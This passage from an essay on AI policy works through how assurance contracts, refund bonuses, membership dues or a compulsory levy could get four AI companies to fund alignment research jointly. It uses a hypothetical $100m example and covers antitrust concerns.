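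Official approval would not end the antitrust risk, because guidance from federal agencies doesn't prevent private lawsuits or claims under state law, as Just Security points out. But AI companies have already put money into two joint research funds without an exemption, so antitrust law can't be the main reason that the sums are small.

### A contract for the four companies

One contract can combine these terms. Suppose each company loses $5m because the research helps its rivals, leaving the programme worth $45m, $35m, $25m and $15m to them, or $120m in total.

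| Term | In the example |
|---|---|
| Target | $80m from the companies by a fixed date, for a named centre, training run and team |
| Sponsor's contribution | $20m, paid only if the companies reach $80m |
| Suggested shares | A $30m, B $23m, C $17m, D $10m |
| Refund bonus | 20% of whatever a company deposits in the first month |
| If the target is missed | The trustee returns the deposits, pays the bonuses and sends what is left of the $20m to independent audits |
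| Compute and staff | Count at what the programme would otherwise have paid |
| Companies' own research | Audited spending figures every year |
| Choice of projects | Independent panel within an agreed scope, with the results published |
| Antitrust | Written agreement, notice to the US agencies within 90 days, nothing about model releases |

The sponsor never owes its contribution and the bonuses at the same time. Bonuses on less than $80m come to less than $16m, so a single $20m deposit covers either outcome. If the companies deposit $60m early and then stop, the trustee pays them $12m in bonuses and sends the remaining $8m to the auditors. The sponsor can't use that money to rescue the programme, which makes its refusal to do so easier to believe.

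At these shares, the four companies gain $15m, $12m, $8m and $5m if the programme goes ahead and at most $6m, $4.6m, $3.4m and $2m if it doesn't, so each prefers that it does. But D can still refuse and hope that the others cover its $10m, which they could afford to do. Requiring all four signatures would rule this out but bring back the holdout problem.

### Bargaining, dues or a levy

Assurance contracts were designed for people who can't easily talk to each other, such as thousands of strangers on a crowdfunding site, but four AI companies can meet. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said in September that his company had been working with Google DeepMind and Anthropic on safety for several weeks, Kitson reports. Companies already working together could negotiate how much each would contribute and sign a contract that takes effect once everyone has signed. This is an assurance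 contract with a unanimity rule, and it needs no sponsor or bonus.

Bargaining lets companies trade. For example, one might accept a larger share of the cost in return for supplying the computing time. Bargaining also removes much of the fear that others won't pay, because the companies can ask each other. But each would still be tempted to pay less, and they could argue about the split for months while each claims that the research is worth little to it. So a sponsor would probably help them more by offering fixed terms, a deadline and $20m than by offering a bonus. Sealed deposits with a trustee would also mean fewer direct conversations about budgets, which could reduce the companies' legal risk.

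Membership dues suit research that continues for years. If dues were 0.1% of sales, companies with combined sales of $50bn would pay $50m a year, and the fund would grow with the industry without a new negotiation. But members can leave, and companies that never join still get the published research. Dues therefore work best when membership brings something else that companies need. For example, if customers or insurers began to require approval from the industry's planned standards body, that body could add a research charge to its fees.

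Of these devices, only a compulsory levy can make an unwilling company pay or raise more from the companies than the research is worth to them. If rivalry cut the programme's value to the four companies to $80m, a levy could still raise $100m from them, but no voluntary deal among them could, even if the public valued the research at $1bn.

Congress would have to pass a levy, however, and in 2026 it was struggling to pass even a narrow exemption. A levy also lets officials choose the research, and companies might respond by cutting what they already spend. The prospect of a levy can help or harm a pledge, depending on the rate. An equal tax would tempt A and B to let the pledge fail, but charging each company 20% more than its suggested share would give all four a reason to pledge.

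### Has anyone proposed this?

Nobody appears to have published a proposal for an assurance contract, refund bonus or matching rule among AI companies to fund alignment research. The closest statements are about slowing down. According to an essay in Lawfare, Anthropic wrote in 2026 that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause" if other leading developers verifiably did the same. This has the form of an assurance contract, in which one company acts only if the others do, but it is not binding.

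OpenAI's charter contains an older conditional promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead notes that the charter gives no measurable test for when this applies, and that keeping the promise might break antitrust law.

A funding pledge would be much easier to write and to check than either of these. A company would need only a letter from the trustee to verify that a rival has paid, whereas verifying that a rival has paused would require knowing what is running in its data centres.
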